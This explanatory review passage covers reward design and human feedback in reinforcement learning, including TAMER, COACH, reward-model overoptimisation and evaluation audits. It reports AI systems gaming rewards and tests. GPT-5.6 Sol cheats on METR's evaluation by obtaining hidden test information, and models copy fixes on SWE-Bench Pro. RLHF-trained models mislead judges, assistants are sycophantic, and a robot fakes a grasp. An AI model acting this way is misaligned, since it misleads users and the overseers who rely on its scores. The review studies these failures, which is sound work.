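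When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had written a reward that failed to describe the task. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. Each number looks reasonable for its situation, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which leaves the agent hungry the whole time but earns it 0.3 on most steps. If it sets out for food nine steps away, it has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty, and once thirsty it loses a point at every step on the way back.

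Most participants (83%) marked situations in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. A TAMER agent could use such marks directly, but an ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds them up. The participants had one hour and one task, and anyone who had passed an in-depth reinforcement learning course counted as an expert. More experienced designers might do better, although the driving papers give little reason to think so.

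Designers who write a reward function by trial and error also fit it to the algorithm they are using. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The agreement between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With one function, agents spent about 94,000 training steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 12,600 at 0.99.

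In the study with participants, 15 of 22 people tried and dropped a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test, because success with any one of the three was enough and Booth and colleagues ignored the settings that the participants chose. The experiment with 5,196 functions is stronger evidence that a reward function can work well for one learner but badly for another.

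A reward function can also work in the situations its designer thought of and fail in new ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the function as evidence about what the designer wants. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), most known cases of reward hacking involve functions that give too much reward for something, which suggests that a few targeted corrections may be enough.

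### Tests and scorers for current language models

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the coded reward in RLVR is often the sum of two checks, one for whether the final answer is correct and one for whether the response follows a set format that helps the program find the answer. A model can pass the format check without solving the problem, and Ackermann and colleagues list excessive attention to format among the failures that their training method avoids. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run where the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

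More detailed evidence about current models comes from evaluations, where the programs that grade models are the same kind of check as RLVR rewards. A faulty check in an evaluation misleads the people who read the results, and in training it would also make the model more likely to repeat whatever passed.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem.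 The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how one scores the runs with cheating.

| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest is about 24 times as long. Part of the spread comes from a shortage of long tasks, since only five of the 228 in the suite take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reports. But if METR had relied on the automatic scorer alone, the cheating would have counted as success. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect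 how often a model cheats.

Faulty tests are common even in benchmarks that experts have screened. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's audit of February 2026 covered 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, like the function name in the type-hint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For instance, one problem's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

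The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for a strong model, where one would expect broken tests. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, and the audit did not cover the rest. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning contained details from the project's release notes that were not in the task description. A test that rejects most correct solutions can thus favour a model that has memorised the original solution.

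OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers considered lax tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents.

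The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so these models must have passed some broken ones. They may have benefited from lax tests, guessed correctly or already known the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

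Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, gives a second-hand estimate of how much such copying matters. It reports that the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, where a copied fix passes the tests just as an original one does. When Cursor blocked access to the existing fixes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If both figures describe the same runs, the model looked up the answer to more than half of all tasks but could solve most of those without help.

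### What coded rewards do well

A program applies the same standards every time, so its scores are repeatable. Pan and colleagues could compare agents of very different sizes because one formula scored them all, and METR could score the same set of runs under three different rules. But scores are repeatable only if the environment is fixed too. In the original version of SWE-bench, some tests could wrongly fail just because the operating system or version of Python was different.

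Each automated judgement also takes very few resources. OpenAI chose the problems for its first audit using results from 64 independent runs of o3. Across all 500 problems, the tests could grade those 32,000 attempts without anybody reading them. Having at least six engineers review each of 138 problems took at least 828 reviews. OpenAI describes grading by trained reviewers as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

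People can also inspect a coded reward directly. Knox and colleagues found that a crash scored higher than staying parked by putting both trips into the formula, without training a car. In the type-hint task, a programmer can find the single line of the tests that makes correct solutions fail, and change it. Nobody can read the standards of a trainer or a learned reward model this way, and a learned model has errors of its own. But inspection depends on researchers publishing the details. Only one of the ten driving papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that ended a trip. Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

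## How does human feedback mislead an agent?

Some errors in human feedback are random, such as a slip of the finger, and others are systematic, such as a habit of rating everything too kindly. Suppose an agent averages n ratings of the same action, and each rating is off by a fixed bias b plus random noise with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of the average is

b² + s²/n.

With b = 0.3 and s = 1, the error is 1.09 for one rating, 0.19 for ten and 0.091 for a thousand. More ratings reduce the error from noise but leave the 0.09 that comes from the bias.

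The harm a bias does depends on how the agent uses the ratings. A trainer who rates every action 0.3 too high doesn't mislead a TAMER agent, because it only picks the action with the highest predicted rating. The same bias can badly mislead an agent that adds up ratings over time.

### Encouragement and advance hints

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, built a game called Sophie's Kitchen to find out how untrained people use a reward signal. In the game, a simulated robot has to learn to bake a cake, a task with about 10,000 states. Eighteen people trained the robot by sending signals between −1 and 1 with the mouse. They could also click on an object to show that a signal was about it. The robot ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values, and treated every signal as ordinary reward for what had just happened.

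On average, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot still behaved badly, so the robot's progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they stopped sending negative signals because the robot did not visibly react to them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

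People also used rewards to tell the robot what to do next, although the instructions described the signals as feedback. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. For eight people, fewer than half of their messages about objects were about the one the robot had used last. Q-learning credits the reward to the robot's last action, so if the robot has just put down the eggs when the trainer rewards the bowl, it learns to put down the eggs.

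Despite these habits, 17 of the 18 participants taught the robot the task. But the habits suggested that hints should have their own channel. In a second paper with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to accept guidance and reported significant improvements on several measures in another user study. Trainers also use the reward signal less for encouragement when they have a separate button for it.

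Trainers also adjust to the learner. The number of signals per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and participants said in interviews that they had sent more once they realised their feedback was working. Many tried messages about objects and stopped when these had no special effect. Feedback collected with one algorithm may therefore not reliably predict how the same people would train another.

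Even silence can mean different things from different trainers. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some trainers mainly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, while others mainly punished or gave very little feedback. In another experiment, researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the agent would interpret it. Clear instructions are an easy remedy, provided the agent interprets silence the way the trainers were told it would.

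### Generous trainers and the distant future

Later experiments confirmed the bias towards praise. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked back at 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. They found that 45 had given more positive than negative reward and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise to agents that could not clear ten lines in a game.

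This generosity causes problems when an agent looks far ahead. If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 per step forever, the discounted total is 0.5 / (1 − γ), which is 0.5 when γ is 0, about 1.7 when γ is 0.7, 5 when γ is 0.9, and 50 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, the total is infinite. In a task that ends at the goal, reaching the goal also ends the praise, so a far-sighted agent may do better by going in circles. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. A larger reward at the goal cannot fix it when γ is 1, because endless small rewards add up to more than any finite reward.

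To test the idea, Knox and Stone took models of 19 trainers from the earlier Mountain Car experiment and used each as the reward function for a new agent. With γ = 1, all 19 agents ended up failing to reach the goal within the 400-step limit, the worst possible performance. With γ = 0.99, 18 failed. All 19 collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though they performed worse at the task.

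These trainers had taught TAMER agents, which act as if γ were 0, and might have trained a far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment with 42 people, each of whom trained an agent with one of five discount factors. The agent had to cross a small grid whose shortest route took 19 moves. Fewer trainers succeeded at higher discount factors. With only seven to ten people per group, the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not statistically significant, but the difference between 0 and 1 was very clear.

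Some trainers adapted. One whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, the reward models fitted to feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one loop that earned net praise.

An agent that considers only the next rating avoids the problem, but its trainer has to teach it the right action in every kind of situation and cannot simply tell it where to go. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, instead sent the agent back to the start when it reached the goal, so finishing no longer meant giving up future reward.

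With this change, agents generally performed well at every discount factor below 1. Far-sighted agents could also learn where the goal was instead of memorising a route, so they could cope better if something blocked the usual path. But the grid had only 30 states, and the agent could recalculate the value of all of them about 40 times per move. When Knox and Stone made it update nearby states more often than distant ones, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do, performance fell and the bias towards praise caused problems again. It is therefore uncertain whether the remedy works in larger tasks.

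### Praise for improvement

TAMER assumes that, apart from random variation, a trainer always judges the same action in the same situation the same way. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption by asking people to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing a green area. Participants rated every step on a scale from −50 (labelled a mild electric shock) to 50 (labelled praise and treats).

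The researchers programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two runs, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green area, an "alright" dog avoided it but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the best route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. The first step of that run was therefore the same in all three groups, but the ratings differed.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
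|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. A model of the trainer based only on the state and the action cannot represent this difference. More data would only improve its estimate of the average feedback. The experiment measured reactions to a single step, and the researchers had told participants how good their dog was, so the effect may be smaller when trainers have to judge that themselves.

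MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the value of the state, the average of the action values weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. In the earlier Mountain Car example, Q was −125 for pushing straight at the hill and −110 for backing away. Suppose Q is −118 for coasting and the agent already acts well everywhere else.

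If the agent almost always pushes ahead, V is about −125. Coasting then has an advantage of about +7, and backing away has an advantage of about +15. Once the agent has learned to back away nearly every time, V is about −110. The advantage of backing away shrinks to about 0, and coasting's falls to −8. A trainer who follows the advantage would therefore praise coasting at first, as an improvement, and punish it later, as people did with the dog. The trainer would also praise backing away, the best action, less and less as it became routine.

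Other researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but fatigue could explain that too. In Sophie's Kitchen, though, feedback became more frequent over most of the session. The change of sign in the dog experiment is better evidence, because fatigue would not make people punish a step they would otherwise have praised.

### How COACH uses feedback

*Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans* (COACH) is a learning algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea. Many reinforcement learning algorithms have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH puts the trainer in the critic's place. After action a in state s, it changes the policy by

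θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, α is a small step size, f is the feedback and π(s, a) is the probability of choosing a. The gradient ∇π(s, a) gives the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that the agent tries some actions more often than others.

Suppose the agent has two actions and its policy has one parameter, θ. The probability π of backing away is σ(θ), the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula, so ∇π/π for that action is 1 − π. Suppose also that π starts at 0.2 and α is 0.5. If the agent backs away and the trainer presses +1, θ rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 and π rises to about 0.27. If the trainer presses −1 instead, π falls to about 0.14, and if the trainer presses nothing, π stays the same.

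The mathematics behind actor-critic methods explains why the advantage is suitable feedback. If the feedback f equals Q(s, a), the average update moves the policy in the direction that increases its expected return. Subtracting V(s) to get the advantage doesn't change that average. Action probabilities must add up to 1, so any increases are balanced by equal decreases, and the terms containing V(s) cancel. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH therefore converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

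Real trainers can only meet this condition roughly. They have to guess the agent's policy from its behaviour, and with a key press they can signal "better" or "worse" but not by how much.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds based on camera images. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that required combining things it had already learned.

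TAMER tended to forget because it treats each signal as an example of the correct rating. Many rapid presses might teach the agent to predict 5 for staying still and 2 for moving forward. If the robot then stays still and the trainer approves with a single +1, TAMER computes an error of 1 − 5 = −4 and lowers its prediction for staying still, possibly below 2, so the praise can make the robot move. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect consistently with a real robot. In COACH, praise always makes the action more likely.

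The setup of the comparison with TAMER favoured COACH, however, because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports. The results are also qualitative, so they show that COACH can work on a robot but not how well ordinary users would do with it.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended the method to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their agent learned tasks in Minecraft from raw images with 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. The theory calls for choosing actions at random according to their probabilities, but trainers found it hard to judge an agent that kept switching between behaviours, so the agent always took the most probable action.

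In theory, COACH can also behave sub-optimally, even with the type of feedback it was designed for. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, showed this for feedback based on reward, on the desired policy and on the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with each type. That is reassuring for trainers who stick to one type, but people may mix them.

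### A little bad advice goes a long way

Researchers can study inconsistent trainers in simulation, where they control how often the trainer is wrong. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) used artificial trainers to help a simulated robot learn to wipe a table. The robot had to clean both halves with a sponge and move a cup out of the way. It received a reward of 1 for finishing, −1 for a mistake it could not recover from, and −0.01 for other steps. The trainers suggested actions in advance instead of judging them afterwards.

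Cruz and colleagues varied how often the trainer gave advice, how often the advice was right (its *consistency*) and how often the robot followed it. When the trainer advised on a quarter of the steps, advice that was right 75% or 80% of the time gave little or no improvement over learning without advice. With advice that was right 95% of the time, the robot did about as well as with perfect advice. More frequent advice helped little, and it made performance slightly worse when the advice was right 75% of the time.

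A rough calculation shows why consistency matters. Suppose a run takes 16 steps and one wrong action can ruin it. If the trainer advises on four steps, all the advice is right with probability C⁴, which is 0.41 when C = 0.8 and 0.81 when C = 0.95. If the trainer advises on every step, these probabilities fall to 0.03 and 0.44. The trainer's random errors don't average out, because the robot acts on each piece of advice immediately. An agent that collected several opinions before acting, as in the earlier ten-choice task, could tolerate a much lower C.

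One remedy was to let the robot ignore some advice. With C = 0.25, robots that followed only a quarter of the suggestions did much better than those that followed more. But ignoring advice at random also discards good advice, so it makes more sense to estimate how reliable the trainer is.

The best performer was not the best trainer either. Cruz and colleagues let 100 agents learn the task alone, then picked trainers from them. One agent specialised in the shortest route and collected a total reward of 333 while learning. Another explored both possible routes and collected −13. The explorer was the better trainer because it had also learned what to do in situations the specialist had rarely or never encountered. The specialist's errors were systematic, since they were concentrated in these unfamiliar states, where repeating the advice would not have helped.

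These results come from one simulated task with 53 states, in which many mistakes ended the run immediately, so the threshold of 80 to 95% may not hold for other tasks. The experiment does show that a trainer can be accurate on average and still have serious gaps.

### Optimising a copy of human judgement

A reward model adds its own errors to the judges' errors, and training pushes the agent towards whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour it overrates. Christiano and colleagues saw this in 2017 when they stopped collecting new comparisons during training. In the Atari game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. This is one reason the main experiments collected feedback throughout training.

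Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on comparisons it had labelled. They optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called *overoptimisation*.

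One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n.

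With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of ten answers gives a distance of about 1.2 and a gain of 0.83. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 148 answers, so most of the benefit comes early. By d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the gain is back to zero, although the proxy score would be higher than before. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

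Larger proxy models and more comparison data both raised the peak gold score. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. In their experiments, this worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. Knowing when to stop requires an independent measure of quality, which they had because the gold model defined the objective. They did not study the effect of people's own mistakes.

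In 2026, Ackermann and colleagues proposed *gradient regularisation*, which penalises large gradients during training to keep a policy from exploiting errors in the reward.

### Behaviour that only looks right

An agent trained on even a perfect copy of human judgement is rewarded for whatever convinces the judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed the problem in that task by adding lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but the fix depended on somebody noticing the trick.

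Wen, Zhong and colleagues later found a similar effect in language models, which they reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge whether answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the models became better at convincing these judges but not at solving the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

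More time or better tools might help judges find more of the errors, and coded tests can find some of the errors in programs. Wen and colleagues also tried looking for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. This method had worked on models that researchers had deliberately trained to mislead, but it did not work reliably on the models in their study.

### Approval and sycophancy

Sometimes the judge could recognise the better answer but prefers another. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that all five AI assistants they tested were sycophantic in a range of tasks. In an existing set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.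 Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Training can turn people's slight preference into something the agent does every time. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, people choose the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives agreement a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A policy that maximises reward will choose the agreeing answer every time, not just 55% of the time. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would measure the bonus more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

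The problem persisted in later models. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They still rated its answers as better, so a developer who relied on these ratings would favour the more harmful model.

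One remedy is to train models on examples in which the user's opinion has nothing to do with the right answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that this made models less likely to agree with false statements. Their tests used questions with a clear format, often with a known answer, so the results are weaker evidence about personal advice, where it is harder to establish what an honest answer would be.

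### When raters disagree

Most reward models treat disagreement between raters as random error. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Either rater mistakes or real differences in preference could explain that figure. If every question has a better answer and each rater independently picks it with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.73 when p is about 0.84. The agreement rate would be the same if raters never made mistakes but 84% of them preferred one kind of answer and 16% preferred another. Extra raters would help in the first case, but in the second a majority vote would override the minority.

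When raters disagree, asking them the same question again can help separate random errors from firm preferences. Raters who made random errors would sometimes change their answers, while those with firm preferences would repeat them. Disagreement often reflects more than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced it to several causes, including vague requests and different tastes in style.

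A single reward model cannot represent a split in people's preferences. If 70% of people always prefer answer A and 30% always prefer B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward about 0.85 higher than B's, just as it would if everyone were undecided and chose A 70% of the time. A policy that maximises this reward gives everybody A. The difference in reward would be the same even if the majority cared little about getting A and the minority cared a great deal about getting B.

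Designers can fit separate reward models to different groups or predict a range of ratings instead of a single score. This preserves information that averaging would lose, but it requires enough labels from each group. It works best when users can receive different answers. If everyone shares one policy, someone still has to decide how to weigh the groups' preferences.

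## Where should human feedback enter when the coded reward defines the task?

When the coded reward defines the task, the trainer's judgement only helps the agent learn the task sooner. The designer wants to use that judgement without letting the trainer's errors slow learning or worsen the final policy.

Knox and Stone studied this problem under the name TAMER+RL. A person first trains a TAMER agent, which produces a model Ĥ of the trainer. A second agent then uses Ĥ to help it learn from the coded reward. Knox and Stone (2012) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* that Ĥ "provides guidance but not an objective".

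### Four ways to use a model of the trainer

The second agent runs Sarsa(λ), which keeps an estimate of Q and alternates between two operations. It chooses an action, usually the one with the highest Q, and then it corrects Q using the reward it receives. In the simplest version, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and α is a small step size. The expression in square brackets is the error in the old estimate, judged by the reward and the value of what comes next. Ĥ can affect the choice of action, the correction or both, with a weight β that the designer sets.

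| Method | Formula | Changes the choice directly? | Changes the correction of Q? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | No | Yes |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), wherever the agent uses Q | Yes | Yes |
| Action biasing | Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), only when choosing an action | Yes | No |
| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise choose as usual | Yes | No |

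Suppose that early in training, the car is at the bottom of the valley and the agent wrongly estimates Q at −120 for backing away and −119 for pushing ahead. The trainer's model gives +1 for backing away and −0.5 for pushing ahead, and β is 2.

With reward shaping, the agent still pushes ahead at first. It receives −1 − 1 = −2 instead of −1, and must learn from such rewards before its behaviour changes. With action biasing, backing away scores −120 + 2 = −118 and pushing ahead scores −119 − 1 = −120, so the agent backs away immediately. It then updates Q using the coded reward alone. Q augmentation leads to the same choice, but the agent also uses the adjusted values when it updates Q. In control sharing, β is a probability, so with β = 0.3 the agent follows the trainer's model 30% of the time and otherwise makes its own choice.

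Once an agent with action biasing has learned the true values of −110 and −125, feedback of this size no longer changes its choice. Even if the trainer ranked the two actions in the wrong order, the agent would compare −111 with −123 and still back away.

Surveys use slightly different labels for the methods of adding human feedback. *Reward shaping* changes the reward, *value shaping* changes the Q values, and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) groups action biasing and control sharing as *policy shaping*.

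### Eight methods on Mountain Car

In 2010, Knox and Stone tested these four methods and four others on Mountain Car. They used two of the 19 trainer models they had collected earlier, the one that performed best and one that performed near the middle. Each method ran at least 30 times for 500 episodes. If a method had a weight or similar setting, they tried four to six values, all powers of ten, and reported the best.

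Knox and Stone looked at total reward and at performance in the last 100 episodes. The table gives the results for total reward and compares the methods with Sarsa(λ) in its better setting.

| No. | How the method uses Ĥ | Does its influence fade? | Total reward compared with Sarsa(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward shaping | Yes | Better |
| 2 | Adds Ĥ(s, a) to the features from which the agent estimates Q | No | Worse |
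| 3 | Trains Q to imitate a multiple of Ĥ before learning starts | No | Not consistently better |
| 4 | Q augmentation | No | Better, with suitable starting values |
| 5 | Adds "do what the trainer's model prefers" as an extra action | No | Better with the best trainer model, much worse with the typical one |
| 6 | Action biasing | Yes | Best of the eight |
| 7 | Control sharing | Yes | Second best |
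| 8 | Adds a bonus based on changes in the highest Ĥ available | No | Little effect |

With the typical trainer model, several methods collected more reward than either the TAMER agent or Sarsa(λ). With the best trainer model, only action biasing and control sharing collected more total reward than a TAMER agent using that model alone.

When Knox and Stone ran Sarsa(λ) alone for 1,000 episodes, almost all the methods that had finished ahead of it after 500 were still ahead. The trainer's guidance therefore led to policies that Sarsa(λ) had not found in twice as many episodes, although it might have found them eventually.

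The three methods that altered the agent's model of Q at the start (2, 3 and 5) were among the worst four. Knox and Stone suggest that the settings they had tuned for the original model no longer suited the altered one. The influence of three of the four best methods shrank by 2% after each episode. Control sharing, for example, always followed the trainer's model at first, but did so about half the time after 34 episodes and about 13% of the time after 100.

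Given these results, action biasing and control sharing may have succeeded because they do not change how Q is corrected or because their influence fades over time. The 2010 experiment could not separate these explanations because it did not test either method with a constant weight.

### High and low starting values

Knox and Stone tried two initial estimates of the agent's Q values, an *optimistic* one with every value at 0 and a *pessimistic* one with every value at about −120. The car loses a point per step, so 0 is better than any policy can achieve. A good policy reaches the goal from any state in roughly 120 steps or fewer, so its return is about −120 or higher.

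Without human feedback, Sarsa(λ) did better with the optimistic start. The agent tries an action, finds that it is worse than 0, and moves on to one it hasn't tried, so it explores thoroughly. But when Knox and Stone added human feedback, nearly every method did better with the pessimistic start.

The mechanism that encourages exploration also undermines the trainer's advice. Suppose the agent follows the trainer's model and backs away, and after a few attempts Q for that action has dropped from 0 to −3. The actions the trainer advised against are still at 0, so following the advice has made the recommended action look worse than the alternatives. The agent can correct this only by trying the bad actions too, which the advice was meant to prevent.

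Starting the action values at −120 provides a rough test of the trainer's advice. If following the advice leads to the goal in 105 steps, the value of the recommended action rises towards −105 and the agent comes to prefer that action even without the advice. If following it takes 150 steps, the value falls below −120 and the agent begins to favour other actions.

To set pessimistic initial Q values, the designer has to know roughly how well a good policy does, which Knox and Stone knew from earlier experiments. They tried the pessimistic start only after the optimistic one had given disappointing results, so their explanation came after the fact, though they did check it by following individual Q values through the first few episodes.

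### A second task and a range of weights

Results from one task, using the best weight for each method, are weak grounds for advising other designers, who would have to find a good weight themselves. In 2012, Knox and Stone therefore repeated the Mountain Car experiment with the four main methods and added a second task, *cart pole*, in which a cart moves left and right to balance an upright pole. The coded reward is +1 for each step that the pole stays close enough to vertical. They also varied β.

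On Mountain Car, action biasing and control sharing beat both Sarsa(λ) and the TAMER agent, in total reward and in performance at the end of training. Reward shaping and Q augmentation beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures but beat the TAMER agent only at the end. On cart pole, action biasing and control sharing again beat both Sarsa(λ) and the TAMER agent on every measure. Q augmentation did too, but it performed significantly worse than the other two methods. Reward shaping did not significantly change Sarsa(λ)'s performance, even with the best weight tested.

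Knox and Stone judged how hard β was to set by how badly each method did with its worst value, how wide the useful range was, and whether any value worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, with neither clearly better than the other, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. For action biasing, the upper end of the effective range was around 100 on Mountain Car and 200 on cart pole, so a designer could have used a rough value from one task on the other.

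They concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the correction of Q. Q augmentation does both and ranked in the middle. Its result also makes fading a less likely explanation for the ranking, because it did better than reward shaping on cart pole even though its weight was constant in these tests and reward shaping's weight faded.

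Most earlier proposals for combining human feedback with a coded reward favoured reward shaping. Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen robot, for instance, added the two together. Knox and Stone suspect that shaping was popular partly because the word "reward" makes a trainer's signal look like something to add to the coded reward. But approval is closer to Q than to R, so an agent that adds it to R and then sums over future steps counts the same later benefits repeatedly.

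Reward shaping also keeps influencing the agent after β reaches zero, because Q still includes past praise and criticism. The agent has to unlearn these by revisiting the same situations. With action biasing, the agent chooses by Q alone as soon as β reaches zero, and Q was only ever updated from the coded reward.

The evidence is limited to two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and one of the researchers trained the only model used for cart pole. Their 2012 paper also introduces a rule that changes β while a person is still training the agent.

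### Earning reward by going nowhere

Reward shaping can do worse than fail to help. Suppose an agent moves along a line towards a goal. Each step costs 0.1 under the coded reward. The trainer gives +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, which is the right way round but a little generous. If the agent steps forward and then back, it ends up where it started, having collected

(−0.1 + β) + (−0.1 − 0.5β) = −0.2 + 0.5β.

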